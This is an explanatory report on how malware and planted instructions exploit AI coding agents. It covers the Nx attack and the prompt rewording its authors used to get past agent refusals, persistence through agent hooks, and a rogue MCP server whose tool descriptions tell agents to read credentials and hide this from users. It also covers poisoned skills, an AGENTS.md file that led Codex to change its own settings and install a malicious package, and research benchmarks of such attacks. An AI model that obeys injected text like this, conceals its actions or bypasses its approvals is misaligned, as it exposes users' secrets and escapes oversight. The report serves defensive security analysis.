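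## What does malware do when it finds a coding agent on the machine?

Malware has used installed coding agents in three ways: to search the machine for valuable files, to restart itself through the agent's settings, and to collect credentials through a tool added to the agent. In all these cases, the agent's own software is genuine, and the malicious code arrives separately, usually in a package. The malicious code can read most of the user's files without the agent, and in the recorded attacks it did most of the stealing itself.

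### Searching with the agent: the Nx attack

Nx is a popular tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. Attackers stole its npm publishing token through an injection flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows, and on 26 August 2025 they used it to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, says this went on for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says the versions stayed available for just over five. Strumpflohner may be counting only the time the attackers spent publishing.

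The malware used ordinary code to collect environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the secrets there. This worked only on machines with GitHub's command-line program. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked this way, and more than 2,000 distinct working secrets. An unknown number of other people ran the malware without having their secrets uploaded.

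The malware also looked for three coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with approval prompts turned off, as the Amazon Q attacker had tried to do a month earlier. The malware gave each agent a plain-English prompt to search the disk and write a list of interesting files, then tried to upload those files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

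The attackers changed the request twice during the attack. The first version listed the folders to search and the file names to look for, mostly those of cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The second claimed the search was an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. The third described an ordinary search for configuration files and did not mention security.

Many searches never started. Wiz estimates that about half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed. Most of those had Claude Code, while about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some accounts were out of credit or had invalid logins. Claude Code's option for skipping approvals sometimes needed the user's approval first, which stopped the malware from using it unattended.

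The agents that did start often refused or searched the wrong place. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its searches failed because, by default, it could only work inside the current project's folder. In many other cases the agent searched only the Nx package's own folder, so the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

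Wiz says the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025) found that agents produced the requested list on 95 (26%) of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use one. These two percentages may measure different things. Wiz saw uploaded files in 250 of the more than 1,000 cases it collected, which suggests its figure covers all victims, including those with no agent. GitGuardian also puts the share of victims who had an agent at 33%, which differs from Wiz's estimate.

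Neither figure shows how often a search found anything useful. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded after these searches and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, less than 5% of the 2,000 or more that leaked in the attack. Most of the secrets in these files were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first request was for wallets.

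The worst damage came from the GitHub tokens, which the malware had collected without an agent. Almost 90% of them still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories with the leaked data. The attackers used such tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in that code. GitHub later revoked tokens in bulk, after which about 5% still worked.

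A plain script would probably have found more than the agents did. The first request listed folders and file names, so it was already close to a search command, and a script would have run that search the same way on every machine. A script would also have worked on victims who had no agent, who made up at least half of the total. A language model can read a file and judge whether its contents are valuable, but in later requests the attackers told the agents not to read the files. Wiz suggests that attackers might use AI because it is flexible and unfamiliar, which could help them avoid detection.

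These results come from agents in use in August 2025. A newer model might search more thoroughly or refuse more often, and it is unclear from the Nx figures which effect would be larger.

### Restarting through the agent's settings

Coding agents can automatically run commands, called agent hooks, at certain moments, such as the start of a session. According to the security company Tenable, Claude Code and Gemini CLI both read hooks from a settings file, and developers use them to prepare a project's environment, load credentials or check that they have the right tool versions. For example, a team might use a hook to start a test database whenever someone opens a session.

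The agent's program reads a hook from the settings file and runs its command directly, so the model cannot refuse it the way it could refuse the requests in the Nx attack. Malware that can edit the file can therefore run again whenever the developer starts the agent.

Attackers released the worm Mini Shai-Hulud through TanStack's own publishing workflow in May 2026. Tenable explains that the worm and its variant Miasma searched the developer's home folder for settings files belonging to known AI tools. They added a session-start hook to each file, and the hook pointed to a copy of the malware's loader elsewhere in the home folder.

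Removing the infected package doesn't remove the malware. When a developer uninstalls a package, npm deletes the package's own files from the project. It doesn't undo the package's changes to Claude Code's settings or delete a program the package saved in another folder. The next Claude Code session will run that program, even if the developer has deleted the whole project. Someone cleaning the machine has to find both the hook in the settings and the loader it runs.

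Malware had many ways to restart itself before coding agents existed. Operating systems can start programs at login, and a terminal runs the commands in a startup file each time it opens. An agent hook gives malware no more rights than these methods do. Its main advantage is probably that fewer people and security tools check agent settings, and that advantage will shrink as more of them start to.

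### Miasma and the seven configuration files

Agents also read settings from files kept in the project folder alongside the source code. If an attacker adds a hook to these files in a project's public repository, everyone who copies the project gets the hook, even without installing a package.

Miasma spread through both npm and GitHub on 3 June 2026. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports at least 286 malicious versions across 57 npm packages. These versions used a build file to start the malware, one of the routes that npm 12 closed the following month. On GitHub, someone added the malware directly to projects' source code.

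One of these projects was mantine-datatable, a JavaScript library for displaying tables. The malicious change was described as a dependency update, but it changed no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB loader and settings that would start it. The loader contained an encrypted program that searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and could use them to spread further. The same change appeared in five of the maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, so a script almost certainly made it.

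SafeDep could not confirm how the attackers got in, but the timing points to a stolen token. A repository for stolen data appeared on GitHub about 25 seconds before the first malicious change. GitHub suspended the maintainer's account during the incident, and his wife had to publish the warning for him.

The mantine-datatable change used five tools to start the loader. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes two more that other infected repositories used, for a total of seven kinds of configuration file.

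| Tool | What starts the loader | Does a model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Starting a session in the project | No |
| Gemini CLI | Starting a session in the project | No |
| Cursor | A written rule that tells the agent to run it | Yes |
| Visual Studio Code | Opening the project's folder | No |
| npm | Running the project's tests | No |
| Composer, a package manager for PHP | Installing the project's dependencies | No |
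| Bundler, a package manager for Ruby | Installing the project's dependencies | No |

Only the Cursor rule depended on a language model. It described the loader as a necessary part of project setup, and it worked only if the agent accepted this and ran the command. The other six files could trigger the loader without a language model. Four of them belonged to tools that need no agent, so a developer who had never used AI could have run Miasma by opening the folder in Visual Studio Code.

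The agent settings still put more people at risk. Someone who works only in a terminal with Claude Code would never trigger the Visual Studio Code file but would trigger the hook. An earlier version of Miasma targeted only Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, and the attackers later added Gemini CLI and Cursor, presumably to reach more developers.

SafeDep's first report says the malware ran "with no further interaction" once someone opened the project. Its later article qualifies this, explaining that most of these tools first ask whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep believes developers click through this question without reading it, which is plausible because people usually open a project they have just chosen to download. The question also appears only once, so a developer who trusted mantine-datatable in May might not have seen it again in June.

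The infected files were hard to notice. The loader was too large for GitHub's code search to index, so SafeDep searched for the small settings files instead and found 123 infected repositories, though its later article gives 121. In one repository, which belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud business, the attackersused a real contributor's stolen token to change an inactive branch and dated the change to 2020. GitHub's code search covers only each project's main branch, so SafeDep probably missed other infected repositories.

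SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that many projects were still infected on 11 June, when a new search found the loader in 123 repositories in 56 accounts. The total matches the earlier one by coincidence, because some projects had removed the malware and the new search had found others. The loader was on 665 branches, an average of more than five per repository, so a maintainer who cleaned only the main branch could easily have left copies behind. Almost all the projects that had removed it had a security team.

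mantine-datatable's published npm package was clean, so uninstalling it would not have helped. Anyone who had downloaded the infected source code still had the malicious settings after the maintainer repaired the public copy. SafeDep told developers to delete their infected copies without opening them in an editor or agent, then download a version from before the attack.

There is no count of the developers who ran Miasma from these repositories. The five projects had 1,459 GitHub stars in total, which SafeDep uses as a rough guide to how many people had a copy. But people often star a project without downloading it, and many who had a copy would not have updated it during the attack.

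### Stealing through the agent's tools: SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, the security company Socket described a worm called SANDWORM_MODE that tried to make coding agents hand over credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that Socket found it in at least 19 npm packages, published under two names. Several packages had slightly misspelled versions of popular packages' names, and three of them imitated Claude or Claude Code.

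The malware worked in two stages. A few seconds after a program loaded the package, ordinary code began collecting npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency keys. It also searched three password managers if they were unlocked. It sent the cryptocurrency keys to the attackers immediately.

The second stage contained the code for sending out the rest of the stolen data, spreading to other packages and tampering with coding agents. It ran immediately on build machines. On a developer's computer, it waited 48 hours after installation plus an extra delay that varied between machines, according to SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) gives the range as 48 to 96 hours. A developer who noticed the misspelt name and removed the package within two days would probably have lost only cryptocurrency keys.

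SafeDep considers the delay particularly effective because automated analysis usually runs a package for only a few minutes. The delay also makes an infection harder to investigate because, as CrowdStrike points out, a company may have deleted its record of the installation by the time the suspicious activity starts. However, the delay did not hide the packages from scanners that inspect code without running it. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs reports in *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) that the company's scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after they appeared, because a large block of disguised code stood out.

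The second stage saved a rogue MCP server in a hidden folder with a name that suggested a developer tool. It then added the server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. CrowdStrike also lists Visual Studio Code as a target. The user's existing MCP servers stayed in place, so the agent would have kept working as before.

The rogue server offered the agent a set of tools, each with a prompt injection in its description. The injection instructed the model to read the user's SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, npm tokens and .env files before calling the tool, include their contents in the call, and keep this from the user. If a developer asked the agent to analyse a project and the agent chose one of these tools, a model that followed the description would send the credentials to the server as if the tool needed them.

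The server then saved the credentials in a file on the same machine. Raj found no code in either stage that read this file or sent it anywhere, so the theft through the agent may have been incomplete, even if the model did everything the attackers wanted. Raj suggests that the attackers could have planned to fetch the file later or finish the feature in another version. CrowdStrike says the agents sent credentials to the attackers, but Raj's account is more convincing on this point because he traced what the server did with the credentials.

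The published analyses do not report the number of victims or how often an agent followed the injected instructions. A model might have refused, as many did in the Nx attack, or the agent might have asked the user for permission to read a file outside the project.

Other parts of the malware were unfinished too. SafeDep found that one package, an imitation of the yargs library, lacked the malicious file it was supposed to load. A feature for rewriting the malware with a language model on the victim's machine was switched off. CrowdStrike describes a routine for destroying the user's files as if it were active, but Raj and SafeDep both found it disabled in the samples they examined.

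A plain script could have read the same SSH keys and cloud credentials directly, as the LiteLLM malware did a month later. Raj's analysis is unclear about whether SANDWORM_MODE also used a script to take the SSH keys. He says the attackers left the agent to collect them, but he also lists them among the data that ordinary code prepared for sending.

The rogue server could still have helped the attackers later, because it would have stayed in the agent's settings after the developer removed the package and could have collected new credentials in later sessions. Agents also routinely read files and run commands, so a security program might not flag an agent for opening a key file. CrowdStrike compares this to attackers' older technique of using an operating system's built-in tools to blend in.

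CrowdStrike's attempt to detect the worm shows how hard such activity can be to recognise. Of the 14 malware behaviours CrowdStrike studied, 9 produced a usable signal, but only 2 were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. These figures describe one company's product and cover much more than the rogue server. Some of the hardest behaviours to detect were ordinary operations, such as publishing packages and changing code, which build machines perform thousands of times a day without any agent.

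The malware did not need the agent even to keep stealing after the package was gone. The second stage also changed Git, the program developers use to record changes to their code, so that new projects on the machine would contain malicious Git hooks. These hooks ran whenever the developer saved or uploaded a set of changes. They looked for npm tokens and, unlike the rogue MCP server, sent them to the attackers.

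## Can text alone make an agent install or run malicious code?

Text alone can make an agent install or run malicious code, although most of the evidence comes from experiments. In tests with realistic files, coding agents installed untrusted packages, changed their own settings and ran harmful code because of text they had read. Recorded attacks are less clear evidence. The largest, on a marketplace for agent skills, seems mainly to have tricked people into running the malware themselves. In October 2026, a security company reported that a customer's agent had tried to install a malicious package because of a planted text file.

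### Why instructions belong to the supply chain

Suppose someone edits a project's README, the introductory guide in its main folder, to say that users need one more package. An ordinary program doesn't act on its own documentation, so the edit has no effect until a person reads it and installs the package. But a coding agent that is setting up the project also reads the README, and may install the package itself.

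Skills, instruction files and the tool descriptions of MCP servers can influence an agent in the same way. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. The agent can already use the user's files, shell and saved logins, so the attacker only has to get it to misuse them.

A sentence that recommends a "required component" contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. Scanners can also miss settings files that contain commands. Google describes a malicious project file that someone submitted on 19 March to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. The scanners missed it for several days, though VirusTotal's own analysis tool flagged the behaviour the file implied.

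Some malicious project files, such as the Miasma worm's hooks, work without persuading a model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) explains that once a user trusts a project folder, its code can run before the user types anything. Datadog had earlier shown that some skills can run commands before the model sees their text.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, the agent that an altered version of Cline installed on people's machines. In late January 2026, attackers signed up as developers and uploaded malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency and productivity tools, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

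Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc. The other six used different methods to steal credentials or gain lasting access.

Later counts vary widely. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen below 8% because the marketplace had grown even faster. VPNCentral reports that researchers had already linked 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February. The higher total may include skills that ClawHub removed before Koi could scan them, or the researchers may have used a broader definition. A single account had uploaded 677 of the 1,184, so the total is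 a poor measure of the number of attackers.

Percentages from other studies are also hard to compare. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) cites reports of up to 47%, but that figure includes skills with security weaknesses. A skill that stores a password carelessly puts its user at risk, but its developer may have meant no harm. For early February, Koi's 12% is the most useful estimate because it covers the whole marketplace and counts only malicious skills.

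Most of the malicious skills contained no obviously harmful code, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace*. They instructed users to install supposed prerequisites, often from a password-protected archive, which an automatic scanner usually can't open. SC Media also describes instructions written for people, with separate steps for Windows and macOS. An agent with permission to run commands might have followed the same steps. But ClawHavoc is better evidence that attackers can fool people with a skill's text than that they can control an agent with it.

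### How a malicious skill could reach an agent

*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao et al., 2026) counts 1.43 million public skills, nine times as many as three months earlier. An attacker who publishes another has to get agents or their users to find and choose it.

Saha and colleagues tested how much added wording could raise a skill's search ranking. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub and added a short phrase, about 1% of the average file's length, to each one's main text file. Many search systems turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rank results by how close their numbers are to those of the user's search. The researchers chose phrases that moved each skill's numbers closer to those of a search such as "email". With an OpenAI search model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of comparisons and ranked in the top ten of its category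 80% of the time.

ClawHub also rewards popularity, so they ran a second test with an approximation of its ranking formula:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The altered skills still won 74% of comparisons when the researchers gave them 579 downloads, the average in a sample of ClawHub skills. In a harder test, the researchers compared altered skills that had no downloads with newly published real skills. The altered skills won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, as the real skills gained downloads.

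The logarithm explains the sudden drop. If it is a natural logarithm, a skill's first ten downloads add about 0.19 to its score, slightly more than going from 579 downloads to 5,790 does. A new malicious skill can therefore compete with a very popular one if its text matches the search well, but a rival with a few early downloads can overtake it. An attacker could presumably prevent this by downloading the malicious skill a few times.

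Agents choosing between two skills that did the same thing picked the one with the reworded description in 77.6% of trials, averaged over four models, compared with 50% expected by chance. A real search would offer more than two skills, and the reworded skills in this test were harmless. A malicious skill would also have to pass the marketplace's checks, though Saha and colleagues found wordings that avoided a blocking verdict in at least 36.5% of cases.

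A skill can also bring in another skill. For example, a travel-planning skill might rely on a second skill to read PDF tickets, whose instructions include installing three packages. Someone who reviews only the travel-planning skill won't see those packages. Jia and colleagues found that about 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the PyPI packages in their data came through this kind of reuse.

Developers often copy skills into their own projects, and those copies remain if a marketplace removes the original for being malicious. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, in a public GitHub repository and reported them to the repository's developers.

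### Harmful code in a skill's examples

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested what happens after an agent has loaded a malicious skill. They assumed the agent had already found the skill, so their success rates do not include the chance that it would find it.

The harmful step was hidden in a code example or a settings template. For instance, a skill for publishing websites might include sample settings that send activity logs to a "monitoring service" run by the attacker. An agent asked to publish a site may copy the sample and run it. The skill contains no direct order that the model could recognise as suspicious.

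The researchers used a language model to turn 81 starting examples into 1,070 malicious skills covering 15 categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They tested eight combinations of agent and model. The agents were Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The hidden code got past the defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Direct instructions never worked in the best-defended combination, but they may work in others. Removing the agent's own restrictions made one model run the harmful code 11.3 times as often but barely changed another model's rate.

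Scanners did fairly well here because the attack depended on real code. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, caught 90.7% of the skills. Only 2.5%, or about 27 skills, got past both the scanner and the model's safeguards. The results also applied to agents in everyday use. After the researchers reported their findings, developers confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

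### The file in the Downloads folder

Users choose which skills to install, but an instruction file can appear in a folder without their knowledge. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's monitoring software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

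A website can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't treat text files as dangerous. Forever Security built a web page that saved a text file automatically. The news site BleepingComputer confirmed the download with harmless content, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. But *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) points out that nobody knows how the customer's file got there. A website, a person, or another program could have put it there.

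The attack also depends on how people use their agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts. Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The user must then open Codex there again and give it any task.

Forever Security says about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code from there. These customers are companies, and a company may count if just one employee does this, so the share of developers who are exposed could be much lower than half.

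When the conditions were right, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings, then installed the package. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once in an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

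The file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. This disguise helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. A reviewer would also have had to read several pages of dull text to find the dangerous part.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to send its model requests through what looked like a company's internal server. Claude Code saved this setting in about half of the tests. Its requests then went to the researchers' server with the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

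Once Claude Code has saved the setting, the server can stand in for the model in later sessions in that folder and send back commands to run. The researchers also tried to run code in the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent, which worked in about a fifth of tests. Clubic reports that Claude Code completed the whole attack about half the time, but Help Net Security reports that this rate is for changing the setting, not for running code immediately.

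These results don't show which product is safer overall. The Codex file came from a real attacker and was meant to install a package, while the researchers wrote the Claude Code file to steal a login.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed, much like a browser that displays a phishing page. This argument excuses the companies too readily, because browsers do warn people about known phishing pages. Similarly, an agent could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or always ask before it changes settings for the whole computer.

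NVIDIA demonstrated a different attack on Codex, in which a malicious package writes the AGENTS.md file. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the danger of the package itself, which is largely true because the attacker can already run code on the machine. A file from a website is more worrying because the attacker doesn't need malware on the machine beforehand.

### Setup guides that lead to the wrong package

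An agent can also come across malicious text during routine work, such as setting up a project from GitHub. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested this with Python projects that had working code and an attack hidden in the setup guide, a list of required packages or another project file. The tests covered 12 scenarios and nine combinations of seven models and four agents. Each agent got the same request to set up the project, with no mention of security.

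The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. A later warning counted as a failure because a malicious package could already have run its code. The table shows how often five of the nine combinations caught some of the attacks.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot | GPT-5.5, Codex | Cursor, automatic model choice |
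|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Missing or changed hyphen in the name | 30/30 | 19/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Extra registry hidden in the package list | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
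| Package suggested by an error message | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Agents recognised bad package names far more often than bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that training data contains many warnings about misspelt packages but few about extra registries, which companies often use for their private code.

In one scenario, a project needed a private package from a company registry. The same registry offered a malicious copy of pytest, a popular testing tool, labelled as version 99. When pip has two sources, it normally takes the highest version from either, so an agent that followed the reasonable instruction to get the private package would also get the malicious pytest. Every Claude Code and Copilot combination caught this attack in all ten runs, but GPT-5.5 in Codex never did.

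Models could often recognise the danger if they looked for it. When Opus caught the untrusted registry in Claude Code, it had downloaded and unpacked the suspicious package without installing it, and found code that searched for secrets. In a separate test, Sonnet installed the package in all ten runs, then identified it as malicious each time the user asked for a security review.

The agent software also affected the result. When the registry was on the same machine, Opus caught the attack in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in a larger test with Copilot. When the registry was on the internet, Sonnet caught all ten attacks with Copilot and none with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before it runs a command and Copilot's built-in security instructions. They may be right, but the two products differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show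 which feature made the difference.

The study did not compare agents with human developers. A developer in a hurry might paste the same command from the guide without checking it. Bagmar and Saraf cite an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known security flaws 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The difference is small, and it concerns flawed versions of genuine packages, not malicious packages. Several of the study's scenarios also used only one example of an attack, so their rates might change with another package or web address.

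Every agent in the study refused to install a package suggested by an error message, but Claude Code followed an error message's suggestion in a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) explains that the GitHub repository used in the demonstration contained no malicious code. According to the security company Aviatrix, the error message recommended an initialisation command, which fetched the attacker's code from an internet address record and gave the attacker a remote shell on the machine.

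The two results can both be right. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's study became suspicious because the suggested package appeared nowhere in the project's setup instructions, whereas the 0DIN command looked like a normal part of setup.

Attackers can also put instructions in GitHub issues, as Adnan Khan showed with Cline. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tested this in 4,176 runs with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Some issues contained disguised commands to install packages. The headline success rate of 79% also includes attempts to weaken instruction files or hide scripts that would run later, so it isn't the rate for installing malware.

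Agents doing security work can also be vulnerable. The AI Now Institute built a proof-of-concept attack that targets Claude Code and Codex when they are looking for vulnerabilities. The institute used models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Package names that models choose or invent

An agent may also have to choose a package itself. In a campaign called PromptMink, attackers wrote descriptions of malicious packages to get language models to pick them. A January 2026 commit that added one of these packages listed Claude as a co-author. The credit shows that Claude helped with the change, but not whether it chose the package or followed a person's request, or whether the description made any difference.

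Attackers can also exploit package names that models make up. A developer might ask for code to read an unusual file format, and the model might recommend a package that sounds right but doesn't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name and waits for people or agents to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages they named did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note the names it invents and register them.

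The 19.7% figure comes from older models answering without help, so it is a poor guide to what agents do today. A current agent can look up a package before recommending it, or notice when an installation fails. These checks don't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the registry then lists a real package.

In a small, more recent test in Bagmar and Saraf's study, a project used Celery, a well-known Python tool for background tasks, but the project's documentation didn't name a package to install. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run. That is encouraging, but Celery is an easy case, and a model might still invent a name for an obscure package.

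A package name that a model invents once can spread if people copy the model's text. In January 2026, the security company Aikido found that agent skills on GitHub recommended react-codeshift, an npm package that did not exist. The name seems to combine the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido registered it before an attacker could. An agent that followed one of those skills would have tried to install react-codeshift even if its own model never invented package names.

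## How much does control of the whole computer add to a compromise?

Control of the whole computer adds little once an attacker's code is running on a developer's machine, because that code can already do most of what an agent can do. It adds much more when the attacker can only put text where an agent will read it. The evidence is weaker for other claimed advantages of hijacked agents, such as smarter searching and better hiding.

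### What malware can do without an agent

The LiteLLM malware collected keys, wallets and passwords and installed a backdoor without instructing an agent. An attacker with code on the machine gains nothing by having an agent read a file that the code can already open.

Ordinary malware can also take over the screen, without using an AI agent. On 27 January 2026, attackers exploited the popularity of Moltbot, the agent now known as OpenClaw, by publishing a Visual Studio Code extension for it. Moltbot had no genuine extension. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026), the fake one ran every time the editor opened and installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that support staff use to operate other people's computers. The attackers had configured it to connect to their own server, which gave them lasting remote access.

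Hendrik de Bruin of the security company Check Point warns in IT-Online's *Critical Claude code flaws exposed* (2026) that agents typically inherit all the privileges of the user who installs them, but so does almost any other program.

The altered Claude Code extension shows the limits of those privileges. According to Help Net Security, it could restart after a reboot without an administrator's password, using a startup file on a Mac, a scheduled job on Linux, or a scheduled task or the Startup folder on Windows. But it usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote login, and a hijacked agent running under the same account would have lacked them too.

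Showing that an agent makes a compromise worse requires comparing what the same attacker can do with and without the agent, not just listing everything the agent can do.

### How a desktop agent gets control

The model behind a computer-use agent usually runs on a company's servers, while a program on the user's computer takes screenshots and carries out the actions the model chooses. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a typical arrangement, in which the model receives screenshots and returns commands for PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys.

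The local program therefore has permission to view the screen and click on it. Attackers who replace that program can use this permission directly, without having to manipulate the model.

Operating systems guard this permission in different ways. macOS has one setting for recording the screen and another, called Accessibility, for controlling other applications. The user turns on each setting per application, and it normally stays on until the user turns it off. Programs that the application starts can usually use these permissions too. If a developer grants both to a terminal so an agent can work there, a malicious install hook that later runs in the same terminal may also be able to record the screen.

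Windows doesn't require this kind of consent for ordinary desktop programs. A program can usually capture the screen and send clicks to other windows under the same account, although Windows blocks input to windows that run with administrator rights. On Linux, the older X11 display system lets programs in a session watch and control one another, while its replacement, Wayland, generally requires the user's consent.

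An agent's developer can add its own checks, such as a list of allowed applications or a prompt to confirm each purchase. When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, it recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, an internet connection restricted to the necessary sites, and a person to supervise sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to follow on a personal desktop, where an agent is useful largely because it can open the owner's files and signed-in applications.

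### What could an attacker gain from the agent?

Six possible advantages come up repeatedly, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Possible advantage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Using screen and input permissions that the user has already granted | Only argued |
| Working in signed-in applications that other programs can't easily control | Only argued as an attack, though agents have leaked files by email in laboratory tests |
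| Searching and planning from a general order | Observed in the Nx attack, with poor results; worked better in a laboratory |
| Hiding among the agent's normal activity | Shown in a laboratory |
| Exploiting long sessions that nobody is watching | Only argued |
| Turning hostile text into real actions | Observed in an attempt that security software blocked; shown many times in laboratories |

An agent's screen and input permissions matter mainly on Macs and on Linux desktops that use Wayland, where malware from a new package normally has to trick the user into granting them. Malicious code inside an agent that already has these permissions could start recording at once, and might capture a private message or a one-time login code that isn't stored in any file. None of the attackers in the earlier cases is known to have done this, and on Windows they would have gained very little from the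 agent's permissions.

Signed-in applications give an attacker a better reason to want an agent. Suppose a developer has the company's accounting package open, and the package has no API (an interface for other programs). Malware could operate it by simulating clicks, but the malware's author would have to know where the package's buttons are. A computer-use agent can find them by looking at the screen, even in a program the attacker has never seen.

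A person with remote access can work it out too, but only on one computer at a time. The altered Claude Code extension reached at most 5,000 users. An attacker who spent half an hour on each user's machine would need up to 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Agents on those machines could all do the work at the same time.

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of Moltbot installations that anyone on the internet could enter without logging in, because their owners had misconfigured them. They exposed API keys and private conversations. O'Reilly argued that the greater danger was that an attacker could use these agents to impersonate their owners to friends and colleagues on WhatsApp, Slack and other services. He showed that the installations were open, but did not demonstrate the impersonation. An attacker who uses malware to steal a login token can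 often send the same messages from another computer without the agent, unless the service ties the login to one device.

### Attackers can bring their own agents

Attackers can get much of this benefit without taking over a victim's agent. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) describes a server where an attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw to help run a campaign called Bissa scanner. The campaign exploited a flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages, and succeeded more than 900 times. Credentials for AI services were the largest category stolen. Claude helped the operator understand and repair code, while the operator's own tools carried out the attacks.

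Anthropic's data on 832 accounts it banned for malicious use provide similar evidence. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, conclude that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, to build malware and other tools. However, these data would probably miss many hijacked agents, because a hijacked agent runs on the victim's account, which Anthropic has less reason to ban.

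Hijacking someone else's agent has only a few clear advantages. The victim pays for the model, and the attacker doesn't need an account that the provider could close. The agent is also already inside the victim's network, but an attacker with a backdoor there can connect an outside agent through it and choose a model that refuses less often.

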